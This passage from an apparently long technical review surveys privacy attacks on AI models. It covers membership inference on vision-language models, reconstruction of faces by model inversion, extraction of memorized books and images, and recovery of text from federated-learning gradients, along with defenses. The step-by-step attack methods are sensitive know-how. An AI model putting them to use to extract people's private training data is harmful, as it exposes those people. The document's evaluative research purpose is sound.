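These results support using better captions, but they don't show that text is the best place to intervene, because Wang and colleagues didn't add noise to the image vectors for comparison. The reductions are also small, about 5% of the original score at the best noise level. They also didn't test whether the changes made it harder to tell which samples were in the training data.

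### Early membership tests on images and text

Membership tests try to determine whether a photo was in a model's training set. An attacker can't retrain the model without the photo and compare the results, so the tests look for signs that the model was trained on it, such as unusual confidence. The usual measure of success is again AUC, which here measures how well a test ranks training samples (members) above non-members, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

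*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced VL-MIA, the first collection of test sets for membership inference on these models. To test an image, the attacker asks the model to describe it, then feeds in the image, the request and the description together and records the probabilities of all possible next tokens at each position. To test a text, the attacker supplies it with a black image and no question.

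The team's main score, MaxRényi, measures uncertainty. If $p_j$ is the probability of token j, one version is

$$H=2\log\sum_j\sqrt{p_j}$$

With two possible tokens, H is 0.69 when each has a probability of 50%, and 0.47 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%. The test averages H over the positions where it is highest, and a low average suggests that the sample was in the training data.

The best AUC for images was 0.815 on GPT-4 and 0.795 on the open models, while the best for text was 0.993 on LLaVA. This gap may overstate how much easier text is to detect, because the text result came from 64-word answers used in instruction fine-tuning, the last training stage. For text from the language model's original training, the best AUC was 0.688. The attacker also had the exact text in the text test, while the image test had to rely on a description that the model generated.

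The image and text tests also used different kinds of non-members. The image non-members were recent Flickr photos or pictures generated by DALL-E, while the text non-members were new answers that GPT-4 wrote to the same questions. A model fine-tuned on many thousands of answers in one style might assign higher probability to that style even in answers outside its training data, so the high text score may partly measure writing style.

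### How test sets can fake success

*Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious this problem is for images. The researchers trained a small image classifier to separate VL-MIA's members from its non-members without querying a vision-language model. If the classifier succeeds, the two groups must differ in some visible way unrelated to memorization.

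They also built two control sets in which a membership test should fail, one with two groups of member images and the other with two groups of non-member images. Finally, they used COCO's random split into training and test images, which gives members and non-members of the same kind. The table shows AUC for LLaVA-1.5, using the MaxRényi score on the request's tokens.

| Images compared | Does membership differ? | MaxRényi | Classifier without LLaVA |
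|---|---|---|---|
| COCO and recent Flickr photos | Yes | 0.666 | 0.991 |
| Web images and DALL-E images | Yes | 0.718 | 0.874 |
| Two groups of members | No | 0.848 | 0.973 |
| Two groups of non-members | No | 0.799 | 0.996 |
| COCO training and test images | Yes | 0.515 | 0.490 |

The membership test did best where membership was the same for every image, and it performed close to chance on the matched COCO images. It was therefore mostly detecting where the images came from.

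The differences between sources can be hard to see. COCO's photos came from Flickr before 2014 and show more animals and natural scenes, while the new Flickr photos show more man-made objects. A classifier given only the object counts for each picture reached an AUC of 0.820. The DALL-E pictures had the same subjects as the real ones, so object counts did barely better than chance there (0.532), but a classifier given ten numbers describing each picture's fine texture reached 0.996.

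### Results with matched sets

On the matched COCO images, no method that Zhu and colleagues tested reached an AUC of 0.60 on any of four models. They then gave the attacker full access to the models' internal features and trained simple classifiers on them. Features from the image encoder worked slightly better than features from the language model for LLaVA-1.5 (0.554 and 0.522) and Molmo (0.563 and 0.521), but slightly worse for Cambrian-1 (0.504 and 0.541) and LLaVA-OneVision (0.588 and 0.634). Most of these gaps are within the variation between runs.

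This is a fairly equal comparison of where a model keeps traces of an image, since the images and classifiers were the same. It doesn't compare images with text as private data, because the language-model features also came from describing an image. One partial exception to the weak results was a set of questions about infographics, where classifiers reached about 0.73 with features from either part of the model, although the members and non-members may not have matched perfectly.

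Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *OpenLVLM-MIA*. They trained their own version of LLaVA entirely on public data, so they knew exactly which images it had seen. For each of three training stages, they collected 1,000 members and 1,000 similar non-members. Ten methods scored between 0.407 and 0.527. With 5% of non-members wrongly flagged, the best method caught only 7.8% of members.

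A low AUC doesn't necessarily mean the attack fails, because an attacker can reverse the ranking to turn 0.407 into 0.593, which is better than guessing. But the 0.407 came from the stage that trains the projector, where a classifier using only image features could already separate members from non-members with an AUC of 0.583. A remaining difference between the two groups could explain both numbers.

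### Adding an image to a text test

*Lost in Modality* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen, 2025) applied six text-based membership tests to four models from the DeepSeek-VL and InternVL families. The members were questions from the training part of ScienceQA, a set of illustrated science questions. The attacker masked the picture in one condition and gave the model both text and picture in the other.

When the non-members came from ScienceQA's test split, every AUC was between 0.47 and 0.53. The results hardly support the slight advantage that Tong and colleagues report from adding the image. The image raised the AUC in 11 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 13, for an average gain of about 0.002. Most of the gains were in the DeepSeek models. The membership tests performed near chance with or without the image, possibly because the models had also seen some of the test questions during training.

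When the non-members came from AI2D, a different set of science diagrams, adding the image lowered the AUC in 21 of 24 comparisons. Tong and colleagues interpret this as the image hiding the membership signal, but in several cases the image reversed the ranking instead. For InternVL-1.5, the AUC of one test fell from 0.501 without the image to 0.286 with it. An attacker who knew to reverse that ranking would get 0.714, so the image had made the two groups easier to tell apart. As with VL-MIA, the groups came from different sources, so the test can't separate the effect of membership from the effect of that difference.

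### Testing a set of samples

According to Zhu and colleagues, membership tests become more practical when the developer fine-tuned the model on the data for several passes, the attacker has the original training text, or the attacker can test many samples together. The training text is often hard to get because developers commonly replace web captions with new ones. Someone whose photo ended up in a training set may therefore have the photo but not the text it was paired with.

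Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, used sets of samples from instruction fine-tuning. They split the data at random into members and non-members and trained their own target models, which avoids the main flaw of VL-MIA. Comparing a model's answer with the original answer gave an AUC of only 0.567 for single samples. Averaging over a set makes this weak signal much more useful because random variation partly cancels out. If the scores are independent and follow normal distributions with equal spread, the AUC for sets of n samples is

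$$\text{AUC}_n=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.567, this predicts 0.78 for sets of 20 and 0.95 for sets of 100. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, which compares a suspected set with known non-members, the actual figures for reasoning questions were 0.81 and 0.98. For detailed descriptions of images, they were lower, at 0.68 and 0.86. The team's explanation is that a capable model describes a picture in much the same way whether or not it has trained on it, while answers to reasoning questions leave more room for the training data to show.

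Three of the team's four tests need the original text. In the fourth, which uses only images, the attacker asks for ten descriptions of each picture and measures how similar they are, on the theory that a model describes familiar pictures more consistently. The temperature, which controls how random the answers are, has to be moderate, because all the descriptions are nearly identical if it is too low, and even those of familiar pictures vary widely if it is too high. This test also needs a set of images. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to single images from the matched COCO set, it scored between 0.505 and 0.533 on three newer models.

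Set-based tests suit an artist who suspects that a company used a whole portfolio, or an attacker who has several scans from one patient. They work less well if only some of the samples were in the training data. Hu and colleagues suggest limiting users' control over temperature as a defense. *Are Neuro-Inspired Multi-Modal Vision-Language Models Resilient to Membership Inference Privacy Leakage?* (Amebley and Dibbo, 2025) instead adds a training penalty that encourages neighboring parts of the network to learn related features. On the BLIP model, this reduced an attack's average AUC by about 24% and kept caption quality about the same.

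### Claims about single images

*Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models* (Li, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) reported a successful membership test that used a single image and no access to probabilities. The attacker asks the model for a description, then uses a separate CLIP model to measure how well the description fits the picture. If the fit is better than the average for a group of known non-members, the attacker concludes that the picture was in the training data. The AUC was 0.821 on LLaVA-1.5, 0.736 on GPT-4 and 0.738 on Claude 3 Haiku.

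These results come from VL-MIA's COCO and Flickr photos, which Zhu and colleagues could separate almost perfectly without querying a model. COCO photos may simply be easier to describe, or easier for CLIP to match with a description. For GPT-4 and Claude, outsiders also can't confirm that the COCO photos were in the training data. Hu and colleagues had also tried an older method, based on the fit between image and text, on their randomly split data, but it didn't work on LLaVA or MiniGPT-4. They suspect that modern models describe new pictures too well for the method to work.

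A useful control would be to run the single-image test on a model known not to have trained on COCO. If the AUC stayed near 0.8, the test would be detecting the type of photo. The choice of reference images also matters, because a threshold set on one kind of picture can misclassify another. *DistractMIA* (2026), which also needs only the generated text, calibrates its test with a small public reference set such as COCO, so it could misclassify a suspected image of a different kind.

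### Comparing the channels directly

None of these experiments tests images and text as private data under equal conditions. The VL-MIA collection includes synthetic sets that could help researchers do this. In one, each picture is a random grid of letters and digits, and the matching text lists the same characters in order. Li and colleagues designed these sets so that a researcher can fine-tune a model on a random half and keep the rest as non-members, so the two halves don't differ in source or style.

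A researcher could then test the same samples twice, once with only the picture and once with only the text, using the same number of queries and access to probabilities. Because both versions contain the same characters, a higher AUC for one would be much better evidence that its channel leaks more. The result might not apply to ordinary photos and captions, where the picture usually contains far more detail than its caption.

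## Reconstructing training images and text from a trained model

In data inversion, the attacker tries to recover a training sample they don't already have, unlike in a membership test. The difficulty depends largely on what the model outputs. Language models output text and image generators output pictures, so an attacker can collect the output and look for copies. A vision-language model takes in pictures but answers in words, so the attacker has to search for a training picture instead of collecting it from the output. Even when the goal is a picture, text such as a name or caption usually determines which one the attacker gets.

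### Searching for a face

Model inversion looks for an input that makes a model give a chosen answer. If a model has learned to name the people in a private photo collection, the attacker picks a name and searches for a face that the model calls by that name. Adjusting pixels directly is slow and often fails, so recent attacks search only among pictures an image generator can produce. The generator, trained on public photos, turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. The attacker starts with a random face and adjusts its numbers step by step, using the gradient to reduce the model's loss on the chosen name.

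*Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) adapted this attack to vision-language models. The attacker has white-box access and knows the question and the name, but has none of the private photos. For each name, the attack screened 2,000 random faces, refined the best 16 over 70 steps and kept the eight that did best after small random alterations.

Because the model writes a name as several tokens instead of giving a single label, Nguyen and colleagues tried four ways of using the tokens:

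1. Update the face once for each token in turn, then repeat the cycle.
2. Make all the updates for one token before moving on to the next.
3. Average the loss over the whole name and make one update at a time.
4. Do the same with a weighted average, in which a token counts for more if the model attends more to the picture when predicting it.

The weighted loss is

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\beta_i\,\ell_i,\qquad \beta_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j}$$

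where $\ell_i$ is the loss on token i and $\alpha_i$ is the total attention the model gives the picture at that token. Suppose a name has three tokens with attention values of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. They add up to 0.50, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, compared with a third each in a plain average. The last token might be the end of a surname, which the model can guess from the earlier tokens without looking at the face, so its gradient says little about the face. The attack recomputes the weights at every step.

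The table shows results for LLaVA-1.6, fine-tuned on FaceScrub, a collection of 106,836 photos of 530 people. The first column gives the percentage of reconstructions that Gemini 2.0 matched to the person in four private photos. The second gives the percentage that a separate classifier, trained on the private photos, assigned to the right person.

| Method | Gemini | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One update per token in turn | 44.3 | 21.8 |
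| One token at a time | 31.2 | 9.3 |
| Whole name | 59.2 | 33.5 |
| Whole name, weighted by attention | 61.0 | 37.6 |

Finishing one token before starting the next worked worst. Fewer than 30% of the final faces made the model give the right name, probably because updates for later tokens undid those for earlier ones. Using the whole name raised that share above 95%. Weighting by attention helped less. Over three runs, it improved the classifier's score by about four points, well beyond the variation between runs. It improved Gemini's score by only 1.7 points, with a standard deviation of about one point for each method.

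### How good are the reconstructions?

Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to judge the faces. Their headline result, 61.21%, is for LLaVA-1.6 fine-tuned on images of 1,000 people from CelebA. The table compares the human judgments with Gemini's, in percent.

| Model | Private data | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | FaceScrub | 61.0 | 56.9 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | FaceScrub | 47.9 | 57.2 |
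| Qwen2.5-VL | FaceScrub | 32.0 | 54.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | FaceScrub | 55.1 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | CelebA | 67.1 | 61.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) | 78.1 | 55.4 |

Gemini's figures vary by 46 points, compared with only eight for the human figures. People answering a yes-or-no question at random would say yes half the time, so careless answers would pull every human rate toward 50%. The 61.21% figure is hard to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues don't report a control in which people compared a reconstruction with photos of somebody else.

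Gemini's judgments have a better baseline. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh et al., 2025) tested Gemini on real photos from FaceScrub, where it matched 93.8% of pairings that showed the same person and 4.4% of those that didn't. Its 61% match rate for LLaVA-1.6 is therefore fairly convincing evidence that LLaVA-1.6 leaked something about people's faces, although Gemini may wrongly match reconstructions more often than real photos.

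The search recovers a likeness of a person rather than a specific photograph. FaceScrub has about 200 photos of each person on average, all labelled with that person's name. The search has no way to pick out one of them, so it produces a face that fits the name, with a pose, lighting and background that may match no photo in the collection. A likeness can still harm someone whose appearance was supposed to be private. The dog images reveal very little, because what a breed looks like is public knowledge.

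The generator supplies much of the picture. Ho and colleagues used two generators to attack the same image classifier, which was trained on FaceScrub. Gemini recognized 34.5% of the reconstructions from a generator trained on ordinary portrait photos, but only 1.6% from one trained on faces in museum art. A poor result can therefore mean that the generator can't draw the right kind of face, even if the classifier has memorized it. The generator doesn't supply the identity, though, since an unrelated face would rarely match the chosen person.

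A classifier trained on the same private data can miss this failure. The usual evaluation classifier still accepted 72.5% of the faces made with the art-trained generator. In another attack, it accepted 91.4%, while Gemini accepted 28.4%. Ho and colleagues explain that a search can find patterns that a classifier accepts but people don't see as the person's face, and that those patterns often fool a second classifier trained for the same task.

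### Where the face is stored

Many developers freeze the vision encoder during fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the private information must then be in the language model and the projector. A frozen encoder already produces different vectors for different faces, and fine-tuning teaches the rest of the model which vectors go with which name. The attack starts with a name, finds the matching vectors, and then finds a face that produces them. The attacker can therefore use text to retrieve a photo that entered through the image channel.

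The CelebA results support the idea that LLaVA-1.6 learned the link between name and face during fine-tuning. CelebA has no names, so Nguyen and colleagues gave each person an invented one, which the model couldn't have associated with that face beforehand. However, they didn't compare frozen and trainable encoders, so the claim about where the model stores this information is untested. It is plausible because, in the backdoor experiments on LLaVA-1.5, the language model learned to respond to an image patch while the encoder stayed frozen.

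The paper also tests the attack on LLaVA-1.6 and MiniGPT-v2 as released, using the names of celebrities such as Beyoncé. The images in each published pair look alike, but the paper gives no success rate for these models, and selected examples can't show how often the attack fails. Celebrities are also an easy case, since a model may have been trained on many photos of them at several stages.

If a model answers questions about images, its training text is much easier to recover than its training images. Someone who has a training photo and wants the name that went with it can ask the model, without access to its parameters. Fine-tuning also trains the model to predict words, not pixels, so it does little to make the model store visual details that don't help it answer. An attacker can therefore probably extract exact copies of training answers more easily than exact copies of training images.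 The reverse is true of image generators, because their training loss is computed on the image.

### Copying text word for word

The standard test for memorized text gives a language model the first part of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the original words. But the model can also match those words when they are easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore ran the same test on text the model couldn't have trained on in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026).

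When given 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters and public training data, reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of them. The rate was 1.84% for passages from articles written after its training, so about a quarter of the apparent copying could be text that was predictable rather than memorized. With 50-token continuations, the rate was 0.74% for the original passages and 0.04% for the newer ones. The 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

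Famous books are much more exposed than typical web pages. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of extracting a passage within 100,000 attempts, the chance of success on each attempt, p, must be at least about 0.00003. By that standard, Cooper and colleagues could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, and 18.7% if they allowed small differences. Comparison with a later book by the same author indicated that the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but most of that would take far too many attempts to extract. They found almost no memorization of another book, *Killer Instinct*.

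Commercial chatbots can leak long passages too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025, in experiments that covered eleven copyrighted books and started from each book's opening words. The best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered 95.8% of the text nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of the experiments recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them, and all four models are now old.

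The definition of a match can greatly change the result. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the measured probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a copy with at most five token edits was 0.863.

### Copying pictures from an image generator

The best-known extraction rate for images comes from a 2023 attack on Stable Diffusion by Nicholas Carlini and other researchers, which Sharma and Martiniani (2026) summarize in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*. Carlini's team took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, generated 500 images from each and looked for captions that repeatedly produced nearly the same image. Among the 175 million generated images, they confirmed copies of 94 training images under a strict measure and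 109 by eye. The strict count works out to about one training image per 3,700 captions, and the team had chosen captions especially likely to work.

Later studies mostly start from prompts already known to produce copies, so they don't update that rate. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) reports that nobody has systematically examined newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX for memorization.

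Sharma and Martiniani recovered training pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any caption. They added some noise to a picture, had the model remove it, and repeated the cycle on the result thousands of times. Memorized pictures tend to persist through these cycles. One run of 10,000 cycles, which began with an unrelated photo, settled on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles and later on a room with a white couch. Both are templates that online shops use to display wall art, and earlier researchers had traced both scenes to duplicated training images.

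Attackers can therefore recover memorized pictures without text, but text gives them more control because a caption lets them try for a particular picture. Without one, they get whatever the model has memorized most firmly, such as logos, watermarked stock photos and shop templates, and they also need control over the noise-removal process.

### What the text encoder contributes

Kim and No investigated which part of a caption makes Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training picture. The model uses CLIP's text encoder, which always outputs 77 vectors. These represent a start marker, the caption's words, an end marker and padding, which in this version consists of repeated end markers. CLIP's training directly optimizes only the end marker's vector, which has to summarize the whole caption, but Stable Diffusion uses all 77.

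Kim and No collected 458 captions that reliably produced near-copies of training pictures. They then blanked or replaced some of the vectors and measured how similar each new picture was to the original output. They counted a picture as a copy if it scored above 0.5.

| Change to the text vectors | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank the end marker | 0.95 |
| Replace the padding with copies of the end marker's vector | 0.85 |
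| Blank the caption's words | 0.42 |
| Blank the padding | 0.07 |
| Blank both the end marker and the padding | 0.04 |

Blanking the words left much of the copied picture intact, but blanking the padding destroyed the copy. The generator still worked with the padding blanked, since its pictures matched their captions about as well as they did with the words blanked (both scored 0.29).

The words still matter, since changing an important one before encoding can prevent the copy. The encoder reads from left to right, so the end marker and the padding come after the words and carry a summary of them. Kim and No found that the generator receives this same summary dozens of times. All the captions previously reported to cause copying had fewer than 40 tokens, which leaves more than 30 places for padding.

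They see further support in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses different padding and makes far fewer exact copies. But its developers had also removed duplicates from the training data, so the comparison doesn't show which change reduced the copying. Repeated end markers can't explain all copying. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* that DeepFloyd IF, a generator with a different text encoder, also reproduces training templates.

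In both kinds of model, the text determines which memorized example the model retrieves. Stable Diffusion's text encoder was frozen during training, so the details of a memorized picture must be stored in the network that removes noise, which reproduces them when given the caption's vectors.

### Putting text and pictures on one scale

The published rates can't show whether text or images leak more, because they differ in almost everything else.

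| Target | What the attacker starts with | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 | The preceding 50 tokens | The next 50 tokens, exactly | 0.74% of passages |
| One famous book, Llama 3.1 70B | The preceding 50 tokens and 100,000 attempts per passage | The next 50 tokens, exactly | 12.3% of the book |
| Heavily duplicated pictures, Stable Diffusion | The caption and 500 attempts | A nearly identical picture | 0.027% of captions |
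| Faces, LLaVA-1.6 | The name, the model's parameters and a face generator | Gemini recognizes the person | 61% of reconstructions |

The 61% rate is the highest partly because producing a likeness is the easiest goal. If success required recovering one of the 200 photos of a person, the rate might be close to zero. The books were chosen because models were likely to have memorized them, and the pictures because they were duplicated, so neither rate applies to a random training sample.

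Cooper and colleagues' comparison with unseen text suggests a common measure:

$$M=R_{\text{training}}-R_{\text{unseen}}$$

R is the share of samples the attacker recovers within a fixed budget. M is 0.70 percentage points for the long Wikipedia continuations and 5.7 for the short ones. As in the memorization score for CLIP, the subtraction isolates the effect of training on the samples.

To compare M across channels, a researcher would also have to make accidental success equally likely in each. One way is to set the matching rules for text and pictures so that each accepts, say, one unseen sample in 1,000. For faces, the unseen samples could be photos of people left out of the training data. If the attack produced recognizable faces for 60% of the people in the data and 10% of those left out, M would be 50 points.

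Even then, a face and a paragraph contain different amounts of information. A stricter test would hide the same kind of secret in both channels. A researcher could invent 2,000 people, give each a random six-digit number, and fine-tune a vision-language model on records about them. For half of the people, the number would appear only in a picture of an ID card, and for the other half only in the text. An attacker who knows the names would then get 100 attempts to recover each number. Guessing would succeed once in 10,000 cases in either channel, so a difference in M would be direct evidence about which channel leaks more. The researcher should run the test once with ordinary questions about the cards and once with questions that ask for the number, because a model may memorize a number shown in a picture only if it needs the number to answer.

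### Defenses and their costs

The strongest protection for text is differential privacy, which limits how much any one training sequence can affect the model. During training, the developer caps each sequence's gradient and adds random noise. For any set S of possible trained models, the guarantee is

$$\Pr[\text{model with the sequence}\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{model without it}\in S]+\delta$$

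In differentially private training, a smaller ε means more privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, used this method to train a Google language model with 1 billion parameters, with ε at most 2 and a tiny δ. They tested about a million training passages and found no exact or approximate memorization.

VaultGemma was much less accurate than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size. It scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, the scores were 51.8 and 71.3. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, which may explain part of the gap. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is also limited because it treats each copy of a repeated sequence separately, and repeated text is the most likely to leak.

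Defenses against face reconstruction look weaker now than when researchers proposed them. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, retested them on image classifiers in October 2026, using an attack with a different loss and steps ten times larger. The table gives each classifier's accuracy and the attack's success rate, in percent, for some of the defenses.

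| Defense | FaceScrub: accuracy | Standard attack | Adapted attack | CelebA: accuracy | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 82.3 | 96.9 | 84.5 | 45.9 | 69.5 |
| MID | 95.0 | 39.1 | 59.0 | 80.2 | 47.4 | 78.1 |
| TL-DMI | 89.1 | 15.1 | 45.9 | 81.4 | 28.1 | 51.3 |
| RoLSS-SSF | 86.9 | 34.3 | 49.2 | 42.8 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

MID penalizes the model for retaining information about the input. It seems to barely reduce accuracy on FaceScrub, but on CelebA it lowered accuracy and the adapted attack did better than with no defense. TL-DMI, which relies on transfer learning, lowered accuracy by three to five points, and about half of the attacks still succeeded. RoLSS-SSF changes the shortcuts between a network's layers. It nearly stopped the attack on CelebA but halved the classifier's accuracy.

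The success rates come from the kind of evaluation classifier that Ho and colleagues criticized, so the true rates may be lower. Smith and colleagues found that such a classifier can also underestimate success. For one target model, it recognized 43.0% of the reconstructions, while a version trained to rely on more visible features recognized 90.1% of the same pictures. The adapted attacks usually brought the faces closer to the private photos, as measured by FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network, which suggests that the improvement is at least partly real.

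The defenses also have a drawback besides lower accuracy. Across them, classifiers that leaked less tended to be easier to fool with small changes to a picture. This work did not test whether any of the defenses would protect a vision-language model.

For image generators, changes to the text vectors take much less computation. Kim and No replaced the repeated end markers with exclamation marks and blanked the remaining end marker. On the 458 captions, similarity to the copied picture fell to 0.08. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, the scores fell from 0.35 to 0.34 for matching the prompt and from 5.47 to 5.42 for visual quality. Joo and colleagues spread the generator's attention across neighboring words, doubled the weight of the caption's words and cut the weight of the padding to a tenth. Their pictures matched the prompts slightly better than those from a rival method that adjusts the starting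 noise (0.273 compared with 0.265), at the same similarity to training pictures.

These fixes act only when the generator runs and leave the memorized pictures in its parameters. Anyone who has downloaded the model can switch the fixes off. They also change only the text pathway, and Sharma and Martiniani recovered pictures without a prompt.

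## Reconstructing data from shared gradients and internal features

Federated learning and split inference, two common ways of dividing work between computers, are supposed to keep private data on its owner's device. In federated learning, several participants, such as hospitals, train one model together. Each computes a gradient on a batch of its own data and sends the gradient to a server, which averages the gradients and updates the model. In split inference, a phone runs the first layers of a trained model and sends the resulting internal features to a server, which runs the rest.

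Gradients and features both reveal a good deal about the data. In the best experiments, attackers recovered text almost word for word but pictures only approximately. However, noise or a large batch can ruin text recovery from gradients.

### Matching gradients

The standard attack on images starts with random pictures and adjusts them until they would produce the gradient that the victim sent. Shan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Geminio*, write the objective as

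$$\bar B^{*}=\arg\min_{\bar B}\;\delta\big(G(B;\theta),\,G(\bar B;\theta)\big)+R(\bar B)$$

Here B is the victim's batch, $\bar B$ is the attacker's guess, θ stands for the model's parameters and G is the gradient averaged over a batch. The function δ measures how far apart the two gradients are, and R penalizes unnatural images, such as those with abrupt changes between neighboring pixels.

This method suits images because the attacker can adjust pixels in tiny steps. It works poorly on large batches because the server receives only the average gradient. A batch of 64 color pictures, each 224 pixels square, contains about 9.6 million unknown values. When Shan and colleagues ran an ordinary attack on batches of 64, it recovered nothing recognizable. CI-Net, an earlier attack they cite, could handle 32 ImageNet pictures, but only if someone first replaced the network's activation functions,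 the nonlinear steps between its layers.

Chen and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Inversion Transcript*, train a second network to convert gradients directly into pictures. Its design follows the victim model's gradient calculation in reverse. The attacker doesn't need the victim model's parameters but has to feed data to one participant to collect matching pairs of pictures and gradients. The network's output can also give gradient matching a better starting point.

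Gradient matching works poorly on text because the vectors it finds often don't correspond to any real word. LAMP, an older attack, alternates between adjusting the vectors and changing words, and uses a language model to favor fluent text. It still recovers little from batches of long texts.

### Testing which words were present

Newer attacks on text exploit the structure of the gradient. Each attention layer of a language model multiplies its input vectors by several matrices, including one called the query matrix, $W_Q$. If the rows of Z are the input vectors of all the tokens in a batch, and the rows of E are the corresponding error signals, the gradient for that matrix is

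$$\nabla W_Q = Z^{\top}E$$

Each column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the token vectors. For example, if the batch contains one token with the vector (2, 1, 3) and the error signal (0.1, −0.2), the gradient's columns are (0.2, 0.1, 0.3) and (−0.4, −0.2, −0.6), both multiples of the token's vector.

With two tokens, the columns lie in the plane that contains both vectors. An attacker can go through the vocabulary and measure how far each word's vector z is from that plane:

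$$D(z)=\lVert z-Pz\rVert$$

where P projects a vector onto the plane. The distance is zero for words in the batch and almost never zero for other words. But three tokens in three dimensions would usually fill the whole space, so every word would pass. The test therefore needs fewer tokens in the batch than there are dimensions in the model's vectors.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) explains that DAGER, an attack from 2024, introduced this test for language models. The attacker can also recover the word order if the model reads from left to right, as chatbots do. Each internal vector then depends only on the current token and those before it, so the attacker can extend a sentence one word at a time and check each extension against the gradients of later layers.

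### Longer texts in larger batches

DAGER does well on one long text but has trouble separating several. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, designed an attack for that case, in three steps:

1. It ranks the words in the vocabulary by how well they fit the gradient and keeps between about 1,000 and 3,200 of them, depending on the batch size.
2. It builds candidate texts from these words, favoring those that are fluent and fit the second layer's gradient.
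3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would produce, then looks for a small set of candidates whose combined gradients match the one the victim sent.

Step 3 contributed most to the results, especially with large batches. The table shows scores on GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter language model, for movie reviews of up to 512 tokens. Unlike word overlap, the stricter score takes word order into account, although Li and Li label the same figures ROUGE-L in one table and ROUGE-2 in another.

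| Reviews in the batch | Word overlap: DAGER | Word overlap: SOMP | Stricter score: DAGER | Stricter score: SOMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| 2 | 93.2 | 98.3 | 72.0 | 93.6 |
| 4 | 88.5 | 94.4 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 69.3 | 88.4 | 39.2 | 73.5 |
| 16 | – | – | 31.6 | 76.4 |

LAMP scored 5.1 for word overlap on a batch of four reviews. The newer attacks were much closer to each other on short sentences, with DAGER scoring 84.8 and SOMP 89.7 on a batch of 16 from the CoLA dataset. Li and Li report that SOMP still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews.

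Participants often train for several passes and send only the total change in the parameters, which might blur the gradient. On GPT-2, an older and smaller model, SOMP's word overlap was still about 95 after ten passes over short movie reviews.

### Noise and lower precision

DAGER's test is also sensitive to small numerical errors, which move the correct words off the plane. Kalikman and colleagues' attack, TIGER, minimizes the distance to the plane instead of requiring it to be nearly zero. It starts from random vectors, adjusts them to fit the gradients of the first 15 layers as closely as possible, and then picks the words nearest to them. The attacker has to know the number and length of the texts.

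The table gives word overlap on Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, for 16-token passages. The noise level is the standard deviation of the random noise the participant adds to each number in the gradient.

| Passages in the batch | DAGER, no noise | TIGER, no noise | TIGER, noise 0.00001 | TIGER, noise 0.0001 | TIGER, noise 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
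| 2 | 92.2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored zero at every noise level and when the participant stored gradients as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. With four passages, the lower precision only reduced TIGER's score from 99.1 to 94.5.

TIGER withstands strong noise mostly on single passages. Scores around 20 may also mean little, because common words can match by chance. Participants could probably add more noise than Kalikman and colleagues tested, since fine-tuning Gemma worked about as well with noise up to 0.01, ten times the highest level in the table.

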